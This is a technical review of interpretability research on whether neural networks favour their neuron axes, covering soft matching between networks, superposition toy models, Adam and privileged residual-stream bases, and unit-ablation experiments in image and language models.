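*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) introduces a measure that compares how the units of two networks respond to the same images. If the networks have equally many units, it pairs every unit in one with a unit in the other so that the average correlation between partners' responses is as high as possible. The result doesn't depend on the order of the units, but it does change if one network is rotated.

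Networks often have different numbers of units, and then a strict pairing is impossible. An obvious alternative is to give each unit its best partner and allow partners to be shared, but this makes a very wide network look similar to everything. Take two networks, X and Y, with three units each and no correlation between them, and a third network, Z, that contains copies of all six. Every unit in X has a perfect partner in Z, and so does every unit in Y, so both would score 1 against Z while scoring 0 against each other. Khosla and Williams instead let units split their matches:

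score = maximum over P of Σ Pᵢⱼ · (correlation of unit i in X with unit j in Y)

Here Pᵢⱼ is the share of the total matching assigned to the pair i and j. Every unit in X must have an equal share, and so must every unit in Y. Half of Z's units now have to pair with units they don't resemble, and Z scores 0.5 against X or Y.

They measured this score while applying the gradual rotation Qᵅ that Bau and colleagues had used. If the axes of two networks are unrelated, rotating one network's axes should not change the score. They compared networks that differed in their random starting weights, their architecture (ResNet20 and VGG16) or their training images (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes). In every comparison, in both early and late layers, the score was highest with the original axes and declined as the rotation increased. They describe the shared axes as similar, "though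 obviously not identical".

Khosla and colleagues extended the work to hearing and to brains, and published the full study in 2026. They found consistent axes between artificial networks with different architectures and training objectives, between the brains of different people, and between brains and networks that process the same sense. They also report that these axes have advantages, such as fewer active neurons and shorter wiring to the neurons downstream. Both findings count against the idea that a vision network's axes are arbitrary.

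A drop under random rotation shows only that the original axes match better than random ones. To find out how much better the match could be, researchers can search for the rotation that gives the best match on some stimuli and then score it on the rest. According to de Varda and colleagues, the original axes in convolutional networks and in sensory areas of the brain come much closer to this optimum than those of language models. In their language model comparisons, the average correlation between matched units in different models was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. This drop was small but statistically significant, and it appeared in all twelve model pairs.

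### Evidence that the axes do not converge

Brown and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They also trained pairs of networks from different starting weights, matched their units one to one, and measured how well the matched units agreed. They then made the networks wider, up to 32 times the normal number of units. Agreement hardly changed with width and stayed far from perfect, even though two networks of unlimited width should contain the same units because the random differences between their starting points would average out. Except in the narrowest networks, two trained networks agreed less than two untrained networks with random weights.

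Brown and colleagues also reinterpreted some earlier evidence that trained networks converge on the same units. If the units of one wide network trained on CIFAR-10 are reordered to match those of another, averaging the two networks' weights produces a network nearly as accurate as the originals. But they found that averaging also does less harm in wider networks without the reordering, and even when one of the two networks is random. Wide networks evidently tolerate noise well, and a second network can act as noise, so an accurate average doesn't necessarily mean that the two networks contain the same units.

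Khosla and Williams compared the original axes with a rotated version of the same trained network. Rotation preserves the network's geometry, so any drop in the score must come from the axes. Brown and colleagues compared the agreement with a perfect match and with a pair of untrained networks. An untrained network has different geometry as well as different axes, and its units may respond mostly to crude properties such as brightness, which would make them easy to match with the units of any other untrained network. Their comparison is therefore poor evidence about whether training favours some axes over others, but good evidence that two training runs do not arrive at the same set. The two sets of results are compatible, because the correlation between matched units can be higher than it would be after a rotation and still be far below 1.

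Yamins and Nayebi (2026) give one theoretical reason why width might matter here. In *Contravariance Theory*, they consider two networks whose representations are linear transformations of each other at two neighbouring layers. A ReLU between those layers puts a kink in each unit's response at zero. A linear transformation cannot remove a kink or move it, so wherever the task uses a unit's kink, the other network must have a matching unit, up to a change of scale. They prove that the proportion of matching units is at least m/d, where m is the smallest number of units whose kinks the task requires and d is the number of units in the layer.

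If a task needs 50 units and the layer has 64, at least 78% of the units must match. If the layer has 2,048, the guaranteed share falls to about 2%. The theorem therefore predicts shared axes in networks with few units beyond what the task needs, but guarantees almost nothing about very wide ones like the largest that Brown and colleagues trained. Real networks also meet its assumption of exact linear agreement only approximately, though Yamins and Nayebi prove weaker versions for that case.

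Brown and colleagues found a way to make the axes of two networks agree more. They trained one network, copied its first few blocks of layers into a second, froze them, and trained the rest of the second network from new random weights. Copying two blocks was enough to raise the agreement in the later layers significantly. This suggests that a network's axes depend partly on chance outcomes in its early layers, which later layers build on.

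None of this establishes that the shared axes are interpretable. Khosla and Williams point out that most hidden units are not meaningful, as far as anyone can tell, but still matter to the network's performance. Two networks can share a unit that responds to a combination of curves and colours that has no name. Networks whose units can all be named could also share few of them, if one had units for objects and the other for textures.

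Some evidence suggests that the particular axes a network uses affect its accuracy. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10. Besides training on the usual objective, they rewarded some networks for matching a reference network's axes at a given layer and others for avoiding them. At every layer they tested, the networks that matched were significantly more accurate, and the gap was wider in deeper layers.

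This is weaker evidence that axes matter than it appears, because the soft matching score also depends on a layer's overall geometry. A network can lower its score by choosing different axes or by grouping the images differently from the reference network, which already classifies them well. Grouping them differently would probably hurt accuracy whatever the axes were. The networks in the other group, meanwhile, were guided by a network that had already learned the task. A fairer experiment would reward one group for matching the reference network and the other for matching a rotated copy of it, so that the two targets had the same geometry and differed only in their axes.

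## Whether training favours the neuron axes

The function a network computes does not determine which axes its features lie along. Yet randomly rotating a trained vision network's representation destroys most of the matches between units and concepts, so something in the architecture or the training must have aligned them. Researchers have proposed two main sources, the activation function and the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights during training). They have also proposed that the alignment is incomplete because a network may store more features than it has units, and because chance at the start of training may put two features on the same unit.

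### What makes a basis privileged

A basis is privileged if the architecture or the training treats its axes differently from other directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes a test for the architecture, which is to multiply a layer's activations by a random invertible matrix M and cancel M in the next layer's weights. If this gives the same kind of network with the same outputs, the architecture has no preferred axes at that layer.

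A purely linear stage has no favoured axes, because the next layer's weights can always absorb M⁻¹. An activation function that acts on each unit separately breaks this symmetry, as the fur and wheel example showed.

Concepts may line up with these distinct unit axes when a later layer needs a nonlinear function of a single feature. Suppose it needs ReLU(*a* − 1), the amount by which feature *a* exceeds 1, whatever the value of feature *b*. This function is zero until *a* = 1 and then rises. A weighted sum of ReLU units is piecewise linear, and its slope can change only where one of the units switches on. To bend at *a* = 1 for every value of *b*, the sum must include a unit that switches on exactly there, so that unit's input must depend on *a* alone. A unit with the input *a* + *b* − 1 bends along a different line, and no weighted sum of such units can move the bend.

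Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, describe the general hypothesis that element-wise activation functions make features with independent roles more likely to align with single units. By the argument above, this effect applies only when the task needs a separate nonlinear function of a feature, so it does not apply to a layer that only passes information along.

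### Moving the activation function's axes

If activation functions create the preferred axes, giving the function different axes should move the activations. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested this on MNIST and CIFAR images with small autoencoders, which compress an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct it. Bird applied an S-shaped function along a chosen set of directions, few of which coincided with the unit axes, instead of applying it to each unit. One network had 24 units and 48 chosen directions. The optimiser and the random starting weights favoured no direction, so that only the activation function could make a difference.

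Bird then looked for clusters of activations by sweeping a cone through the plane that contains two of the chosen directions and measuring, at each angle, the share of images whose activation vectors fell inside. The cone covered everything within about 26 degrees of its centre. After training, the share peaked whenever the cone pointed along a direction that the activation function used. The untrained network showed no such peaks, and sweeps between unit axes or between random directions showed no comparable pattern.

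This is good causal evidence that activation functions pull activations towards their own axes, at least in small networks. It is much weaker evidence that those axes are meaningful. Bird found a few directions that seemed meaningful, including one that separated ships and aeroplanes from frogs and horses, which Bird interprets as sky or water versus woodland. But Bird selected these examples by hand and inferred their meaning from ten class labels, and some other directions did not separate the classes this way.

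### When a feature gets its own unit

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network, so the researchers behind *Toy Models of Superposition* made artificial data with known ones. Each input x is a list of n feature values. A value is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance I, which sets how much an error in that feature costs. The network has to squeeze the n values into m hidden numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then recover them:

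h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

loss = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction along which the hidden layer stores feature i. Without the final ReLU, the network does best by storing the m most important features at right angles and ignoring the rest. The loss in that linear case behaves like the sum of two parts:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first part shrinks as the network stores more features at full length. The second, called interference, grows as the features' directions overlap, because a readout for one feature then picks up the others. In a linear network, storing an extra feature never reduces the first part by more than it increases interference.

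A ReLU makes it more useful to store two features in one hidden number. The network can store only the first, with h = x₁, or store both in opposite directions, with h = x₁ − x₂. If it stores both, ReLU(h) recovers x₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers x₂ exactly, as long as only one feature is present. If both are present, for example with x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.5, then h = 0.3 and the network wrongly reconstructs x₁ as 0.3 and x₂ as 0.

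Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is present. If the two features are equally important, storing one and guessing the average for the other gives an expected loss of p/3 − p²/4. Storing both gives p²/3, because errors occur only when both features are present. Storing both is therefore better if p is below 4/7, or about 57%. At p = 0.1, the loss is about 0.031 for storing one and 0.003 for storing both, a ninefold difference. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, storing both is better only when p is below 16%. Above that, it adds more loss on the first feature than it removes on the second.

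The trained toy networks switched abruptly between ignoring the extra feature, letting it share the dimension, and giving it the whole dimension. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) reports a broadly similar map of outcomes from a different toy model.

The hidden layer so far is linear, so its individual units have no special role. Rotating W by any orthogonal matrix leaves WᵀW, and therefore the output, unchanged. To give the hidden layer privileged axes, the researchers added a ReLU there as well, so that h = ReLU(Wx). They used ten features of decreasing importance and five hidden units. At each sparsity level, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the best one.

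| How often each feature is present | Features stored | Units with one feature | Units with several |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 20% to 50% | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 15% | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 12% | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| 5% to 8% | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| 4% or less | 10 | 0 | 5 |

In the last row, each feature activates its own pair of units, and five units form exactly ten pairs. The same architecture can therefore have all of its units interpretable or none of them, depending on how rare the features are.

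*Toy Models of Superposition* acknowledges a weakness in this experiment. Copying the input doesn't require a hidden ReLU, and a network with suitable biases will shift its units to positive values, where the ReLU does nothing. The researchers therefore also trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature, which does require one. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), each feature needs two units. With three features and six units, the network learned exactly this solution.

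They then used 40 units to handle 100 features. When each feature was present in 30% of inputs, every unit handled a single feature. At 10%, a few units were slightly polysemantic, and at 3%, a small number were highly polysemantic and handled the less important features. At 0.1%, all of them were highly polysemantic. In the intermediate cases, many units had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Such a unit's strongest activations come almost entirely from its main feature, while its weaker ones come from a mixture of features. The AlexNet unit with 59 monarch butterflies among its top 60 images may be of this kind.

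Later layers can still use polysemantic units. Black and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which one unit responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. If both are active, their combined input can push a car unit above its threshold, while a clock unit, which gets input from only one of them, stays at zero. Black and colleagues also show a real unit, in a late layer of the image classifier InceptionV1, that seems to respond to dog noses and metal poles.

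### Polysemantic units by accident

In these toy networks, units become polysemantic because there are too few of them. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that units can also become polysemantic when there are more than enough to represent every feature separately.

Random starting weights make every feature slightly correlated with every unit, and training strengthens the useful correlations. If training also penalises the total size of the activations, weak connections shrink to zero while the strongest keeps growing. Each feature then tends to end up on the unit that matched it best at the start, which is sometimes the same unit for two unrelated features.

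The expected number of collisions can be calculated as in the birthday problem. With n features and m units, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1/m chance of sharing a best unit. In about half of these collisions, both features push the unit in the same direction, so they interfere and training removes one of them from the unit. In the other half, one feature makes the unit positive and the other makes it negative, and both remain. That leaves roughly n²/(4m) polysemantic units. For 256 features, this is 64 units in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues found roughly these numbers in their toy networks.

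The estimate is probably too high for real data. In the toy data, no two features ever appear together, so two features with opposite signs can share a unit without causing errors. In real photographs, features such as dogs and cars sometimes appear together. Sharing a unit would then cause errors, which training could reduce by separating the features.

The two accounts have different implications for accuracy. If units are polysemantic because of superposition, giving each feature its own unit means widening the layer or dropping features. If they are polysemantic by accident, a network of the same size could be just as accurate with less polysemantic units, but training fails to find it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, add that rotation alone can make units polysemantic, even when the features' directions don't overlap. They therefore define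 superposition by those directions and by how well a readout can recover the features, without reference to units.

| Why the unit is polysemantic | More features than units? | What would give each feature its own unit |
|---|---|---|
| Features at right angles, rotated off the axes | No | Rotating them back |
| Superposition | Yes | A wider layer, or fewer stored features |
| Accident of initialisation | Not necessarily | Different starting weights, or many more units |

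Some neurons may only appear polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points to language model neurons that respond to one word with several meanings. A measure based on meanings would classify a neuron as polysemantic if it responded to "bank" in texts about rivers and about money, even though its inputs all share that word.

### Does better performance favour shared units?

Superposition could undermine the claim that accurate networks need interpretable neurons. If sharing units among features lets a layer store more features, the most accurate network of a given width may have few units with a single meaning. In the small networks studied in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a penalty on hidden activations removed superposition but increased the loss.

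Shi and colleagues describe a case in which one hidden number stores two features in opposite directions. The best linear readout recovers half of each feature's variance, while a readout with a ReLU recovers nearly all of it as the features become rarer.

The advantage of superposition depends on whether units or computation are scarce. *Toy Models of Superposition* compares networks with equal numbers of units, but developers pay for computation. A unit dedicated to a rare feature is idle most of the time. If a network used computation only for active units, it could split each polysemantic unit into several dedicated ones with little extra computation, and superposition might no longer be worthwhile.

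Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) connect superposition to the steady fall in a language model's loss as the model grows, in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They used a similar toy network, with some features more frequent than others, and controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training term that shrinks weights. With weak superposition, the network stored only the most frequent features, and its loss depended on how often the missing ones occurred. With strong superposition, it stored all of them with some overlap. Its loss was lower and fell in proportion to 1/m over a wide range of feature frequencies.

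The 1/m arises because two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference. Liu, Liu and Gore found that four families of open language models also show strong superposition and fit this prediction.

Their result is about directions and has almost no bearing on individual units. The overlap Wᵢ·Wⱼ stays the same under any rotation, so three features at 120 degrees to one another in a plane interfere equally whether or not one of them lies along an axis. The analysis also concerns the vectors that stand for tokens (words or pieces of words) at the ends of the model, where more than 50,000 tokens share at most a few thousand dimensions, so most tokens cannot have a coordinate to themselves. This evidence doesn't settle whether better models have less interpretable neurons inside their blocks.

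### The optimiser and the residual stream

No activation function acts on a transformer's residual stream, and rotating the whole stream can leave the model's output unchanged, so the stream's coordinates should be arbitrary. But engineers found that some coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigates why.

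A feature that points in a random direction of a d-dimensional space contributes only about 1/√d of its size to each coordinate, or about a thirty-sixth in their 200-million-parameter model, which has 1,280 coordinates. Extreme values in a few coordinates therefore suggest that something has lined up with the axes. They measured how extreme the values were using kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Coordinates that follow a bell curve, as they should if every feature points in a random direction, have a kurtosis of 3. If one of 1,280 coordinates is 20 and the rest are 1 or −1 in equal numbers, the kurtosis is about 73.

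The real model's kurtosis was far above 3, and it dropped to almost exactly 3 when they looked at the same activations after a random rotation. They then tested the possible causes:

- LayerNorm depends slightly on the axes. Replacing it with a version that does not made the coordinates, if anything, more extreme.
- Computers store numbers with limited precision, which might favour keeping large and small values in separate coordinates. But rotating all the weights of the trained model hardly changed its loss.
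- Training itself might depend on precision. They trained two new models with fixed random rotations built in wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream. One model used the same rotation everywhere and the other used a different one each time. Both performed essentially as well as the ordinary model.

The last experiment bears directly on the prerequisite claim because its two models learned from scratch, whereas the rotated networks in the mathematical argument started out as ordinary trained ones. The coordinates of the two models' residual streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. A transformer can evidently train just as well without privileged stream coordinates. But the neurons inside the blocks still had their activation functions, so the experiment doesn't show that a transformer could do without privileged neurons.

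In the model with one shared rotation, the extreme values reappeared when Elhage and colleagues viewed the activations in the coordinates its layers use. In the model with a different rotation at every step, only slight traces of them remained. The effect therefore seems to build up when many layers use the same coordinates. By elimination, Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam, the optimiser they had used, was the cause.

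Plain gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, which lists how steeply the loss changes with each weight. Adam also divides each weight's step by the typical recent size of that weight's gradient. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 1), gradient descent moves along (3, 1) and Adam's first step is (1, 1), ignoring overall sign and step size. In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is about (2.8, −1.4) and Adam's step is (1, −1), which is about (1.4, 0) in the original coordinates. Changing the coordinates therefore changes the direction Adam moves, while gradient descent moves along (3, 1) in both cases.

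Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, tested the suspicion directly. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories with each optimiser. With Adam, the kurtosis rose to more than 100 above that of a bell curve. With gradient descent (plus momentum, which also favours no axes), it stayed at the bell curve's value. Both models reached the same loss, though gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps. They tested only one small model, but changing only the optimiser removed the effect completely.

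Kurtosis measures how unevenly the activations spread over the coordinates, not what the coordinates respond to. A coordinate can have very large activations without responding to anything a person could name.

Treating the axes differently from other directions can also help a network learn. In *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a single artificial neuron with d inputs, of which only s matter, trained on n examples with randomly sampled yes-or-no labels. They proved that any method that treats all directions alike has an excess error of at least order (d − 1)/n. Gradient descent can do much better if each weight wᵢ is replaced by a product uᵢvᵢ. Each factor then changes at a rate proportional to the other, so weights that have already grown keep growing faster than the rest. This gives an excess error of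 at most order s·log(d)/n. With 1,000 inputs of which 5 matter, the two bounds are about 999/n and 35/n, ignoring constants.

The theorem is about input coordinates that already have a meaning. A hidden layer has to create its own coordinates, so the theorem doesn't imply that hidden units must become interpretable. It does make it less surprising that an optimiser with preferred axes can learn efficiently.

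### Twelve language models

De Varda and colleagues ran the most thorough test of what the stream's coordinates respond to, using 12 language models from six families: GPT-2 in four sizes, Mamba in three, LLaMA-3.2 in two, and one each from Gemma-3, Qwen-3 and Pythia. Mamba is not a transformer, so the test covers more than one architecture.

They compared each model with a target, which could be another model, a human brain or a list of linguistic properties. For each unit of the target, they found the single coordinate of the model whose activations correlated with it most strongly on one set of sentences or words. They then measured the correlation for the same pair on a new set, so that chance matches would not count. Several target units could be matched to the same coordinate. They repeated this after rotating the model's coordinates, averaging over ten random rotations, and also searched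 for the rotation that gave the best match.

For the comparison between models, they used 627 sentences and matched one Pythia model with each of the others. This produced the small but consistent drop from 0.27 to 0.25 mentioned earlier. One pair, two copies of the same Pythia model trained from different random seeds, matched better overall, at 0.30, but its score fell by a similar amount under rotation.

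The effect is impressively consistent but small. A correlation of 0.27 explains roughly 7% of a unit's variance, and 0.25 explains roughly 6%. Random axes match nearly as well as the native ones because most of the match comes from properties that rotation preserves.

The target for the comparison with brains was the activity of small volumes of brain tissue in people who read the same sentences in a scanner. The linguistic targets included whether an invented word has the right ending, whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a word belongs to a category (such as whether caterpillars are insects), and people's ratings of words for sensory and emotional qualities.

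| Target | Advantage of native over randomly rotated axes | Models or pairs with an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain, first experiment | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain, second experiment | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| Endings of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammar | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Word categories | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
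| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

Rotation removes 17% and 27% of the brain correlations, but these are very low even in the native basis, at 0.065 and 0.071. This is partly because the scans are noisy. Even the most reliable volumes had an average correlation of only about 0.1 with themselves between sessions. The second brain result also becomes marginal if a match must have a positive correlation. De Varda and colleagues attribute this to an oddity of the largest GPT-2 model.

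The linguistic results matter most for interpretability because the properties they target have names. De Varda and colleagues also fitted linear readouts for these properties. In every model, the weights were concentrated on fewer coordinates in the native basis than after random rotations.

The best rotation did far better than the native basis on the linguistic properties. A single rotation worked about as well for all 16 linguistic tasks as a separate one for each, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.78. The models therefore represent this information in a form that could be aligned with axes, but training has mostly not aligned it. Part of the gap arises because the 16 tasks involve only 23 properties, while the streams have hundreds of dimensions or more. If a linear readout can find each property, and the readouts are roughly at right angles, some rotation will give each of the 23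 its own axis. A model has far more than 23 things to represent, however. The comparison between models is a harder test because it has as many targets as the other model has coordinates, and there too the native basis did much worse than the best rotation.

To find out when the preference arises, de Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models of five sizes at 29 points during training. Before training, the average advantage of the native basis was 0.003, statistically indistinguishable from zero. By the end it was 0.014. It grew in every size, mostly late in training, and was still growing at the last point. The overall match between the larger models rose and then fell, while the advantage of the native basis slowly increased.

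Training therefore creates most of the effect. Yamins and Nayebi's kink argument doesn't predict it, because the stream has no element-wise activation function. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam may be responsible. Neurons inside the blocks do have privileged axes, and they write to the stream through weights whose updates Adam scales individually. If a stream coordinate gets most of its input from a few neurons, it may come to respond to the same things they do. Nobody has tested this yet.

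De Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical" because a random rotation made a difference, which it would not have done if the axes were arbitrary, but some rotation could still improve on them. The coordinates therefore have some real structure that an analysis of only distances and directions will miss, though studying only single coordinates will miss most of what the model represents.

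Doing better than a random direction is also weak evidence that a coordinate is interpretable, because the coordinate can correlate slightly more with emotional ratings and still respond to dozens of unrelated things. The result supports the modest version of the inevitable-result claim, that ordinary training regularly pulls features some way towards the axes, but not the stronger version, that training produces units that each stand for one nameable concept. Because the method relies on correlations, it cannot show whether a model depends more on its best-aligned coordinates than on the others.

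## Experiments that remove units

A unit can correlate with a concept even if the network doesn't use that unit. Researchers test whether the network uses it by ablation. They set the unit's output to zero, leave the rest of the network alone and measure how much worse the network performs. If a trained network relies on its interpretable units, removing them should hurt performance more than removing other units.

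Experiments that remove interpretable units from a trained network test only whether that network depends on them. A drop in accuracy doesn't show that every accurate network needs such units.

### The class selectivity index

Concept labels for individual pixels are expensive, so many ablation studies use a cheaper measure that requires only the class of each image:

selectivity = (μₘₐₓ − μᵣₑₛₜ) / (μₘₐₓ + μᵣₑₛₜ)

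Here μₘₐₓ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μᵣₑₛₜ is its average activation on all the other classes. A ReLU unit's activation is never negative, so the index runs from 0 (the same average for every class) to 1 (active for one class only). A unit with μₘₐₓ = 3 and μᵣₑₛₜ = 1 has an index of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5.

The index is only a proxy for interpretability. Suppose a unit detects wheels perfectly, and four of a network's ten classes are vehicles. If the unit averages 4 on each vehicle class and 0 on the other six, μᵣₑₛₜ is 12/9, or about 1.33, and the index is only 0.5. A unit that responds to a texture that has no name could score close to 1 if that texture occurs in only one class.

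### Effects on overall accuracy

In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed units from three image classifiers: a small fully connected network for MNIST digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer one for ImageNet.

"On the importance of single directions for generalization" (Morcos et al., 2018) tested whether networks that generalise well depend less on any particular unit. Networks trained on images with shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels as more units were removed in random order. Networks trained only on correct labels also differed. Among 200 networks with the same architecture and correct CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new images lost accuracy more slowly than the five that did worst. In another set of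 192 networks trained with various settings, robustness to removal had a rank correlation of 0.91 with test accuracy.

Morcos and colleagues suggest that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so removing any part is more likely to do damage. This explanation doesn't depend on whether the units are interpretable. They also found the same difference when they added random noise to all units at once, which disturbs directions that don't line up with any unit. The result is evidence against the idea that accurate networks depend on a few indispensable units, but it applies equally to units with and without a recognisable meaning.

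In their other experiment, they compared each unit's selectivity index with the increase in test loss after removing that unit. The rank correlation was 0.095 in the MNIST network, so selectivity barely predicted how much a unit mattered. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them to understand a network could be misleading. They noted that they had tested only selectivity for classes, and that the result might not hold for other features.

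### Effects on single classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment but measured accuracy for each class separately. In one network, an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, they removed a conv5 unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms.

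Overall accuracy is the average over all 365 classes, so a drop of 0.2 points is a net loss of about 73 points summed over the classes. Youth hostels and bedrooms account for about half of that loss. If removing a selective unit lowered accuracy on one class by 50 points and left the others unchanged, the average would fall by 0.14 points. If removing an unselective unit lowered accuracy on every class by one point, the average would fall by a full point. Judged by overall accuracy, the unselective unit would seem about seven times as important. The two groups' findings are therefore compatible, because a selective unit can be vital to a few classes even if removing it barely changes the average.

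Other units showed the same pattern as the bed unit. For more than half of the units in conv5, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Yet removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than one point. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of the drop in overall accuracy, but found that it is a good predictor of the largest drop in any one class. The concept-matching score from Network Dissection also predicted the largest class drop, though less strongly.

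They then tried to predict which class would lose the most accuracy when a unit was removed, using only how well the unit matched each concept. They fitted the predictor on units from three networks, and it picked the right class out of 365 for 39% of the units in two other networks. The concepts a unit responds to are evidently informative about how the network uses it.

In a 2020 study, Bau and colleagues removed groups of units from a larger scene classifier. They used the training images to rank the 512 units of its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one alone hurt the recognition of ski resorts, then used new images to test the effect of removing groups. The four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

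| Units left in the layer | Telling ski resorts from other places (guessing gives 50%) | Choosing among all 365 classes (guessing gives 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the top 4 | 64.0% | – |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Other classes showed the same pattern. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%, close to guessing, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. With 20 units listed for each of 365 classes and only 512 units in total, the average unit is on the list for about 14 classes. The network therefore reuses units in different combinations instead of keeping a separate set for each kind of place, as one would expect if many units stand for objects.

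Bau and colleagues also found that units important to many classes matched concepts better than units important to one class or none. This is good evidence that the network relies on its interpretable units, but weaker evidence that being interpretable makes a unit useful. Things that help identify many kinds of place, such as trees and snow, are also likely to be on a list of concepts that people put together. A unit that responded to something equally useful but without a name would match the listed concepts poorly.

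Similar effects occur outside vision. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that removing class-specific neurons from an audio model reduced accuracy on angry and happy speech in particular, while removing random neurons had smaller and more scattered effects.

### Comparing units within a layer

Averaging over classes is a less convincing explanation for CIFAR-10. If removing a unit lowers accuracy on one of the ten classes by 50 points, average accuracy falls by 5 points, which is easy to detect. Yet Morcos and colleagues found their strongest negative correlation on CIFAR-10.

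Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, argue that part of the trouble comes from comparing units in different layers. They trained small fully connected networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing pictures. They ranked the units, mainly by how much a unit's activity reveals about the class, and removed them cumulatively, starting from either the bottom or the top.

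When all the units of an MNIST network were ranked together, removing the least informative units first did *more* harm than removing units at random. When each layer was ranked separately, the informative and selective units generally mattered most. This held for ReLU networks, but the results were less clear with sigmoid functions or with batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales activations.

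The two rankings differ because units in early layers tend to carry little information about the class but are hard to replace, since every later layer depends on them. Units in later layers are more selective and easier to replace. Suppose removing either of two early units, with selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points respectively, while removing either of two late units, with selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, lowers it by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, removing the more selective unit lowers accuracy more, but across all four units the pattern reverses, which is an example of Simpson's paradox.

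It cannot fully explain the CIFAR-10 result, because Morcos and colleagues also looked at each layer separately and found that most of the negative correlation came from within the early layers. *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2018) suggests that selective units in early layers are easy to replace. For each unit, Chen, Ding and colleagues generated an image that activates it strongly and counted how many other units in the layer responded even more. This count was higher for more selective units in the early layers of networks trained on CIFAR-10, but it did not correlate with selectivity in a network trained on ImageNet. The count is also a doubtful measure of replaceability, because it depends on comparing the raw activations of different units, and the scale of a ReLU unit's activation is arbitrary.

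Amjad and colleagues have more direct evidence of redundancy. In the 500-unit last hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 networks, they had to remove roughly the 250 most informative units before the network lost its ability to classify. Yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy, so removing any one of them would have shown almost nothing.

They also describe the opposite case, in which a network could depend completely on units whose individual activations carry no information about the class. Suppose two units are each on half the time whatever the class, and an image belongs to class A exactly when one of them is on and the other is off. Each unit has a selectivity of zero, but removing either one reduces the network's accuracy to chance.

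### Units compared with other directions

Removing any one dimension might do as much harm as removing a unit, and the largest of 365 drops in class accuracy will be fairly large by chance alone. Zhou and colleagues controlled for both problems by also removing random directions. They rotated a layer's activations at random, set one coordinate to zero and rotated back. The largest drop in any class was generally smaller for random directions than for units, in both AlexNet and the more recent ResNet18. Removing units also lowered overall accuracy more, but the difference was tiny.

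In a layer of 256 units, removing a random direction takes away on average only 1/256 of the bed unit's activation, and adds or subtracts a small mixture of the others. If the evidence for bedrooms were spread thinly over the whole layer, removing one unit would have an equally small effect. Removing a unit has a larger effect, which shows that information about particular classes is concentrated in individual units to some degree.

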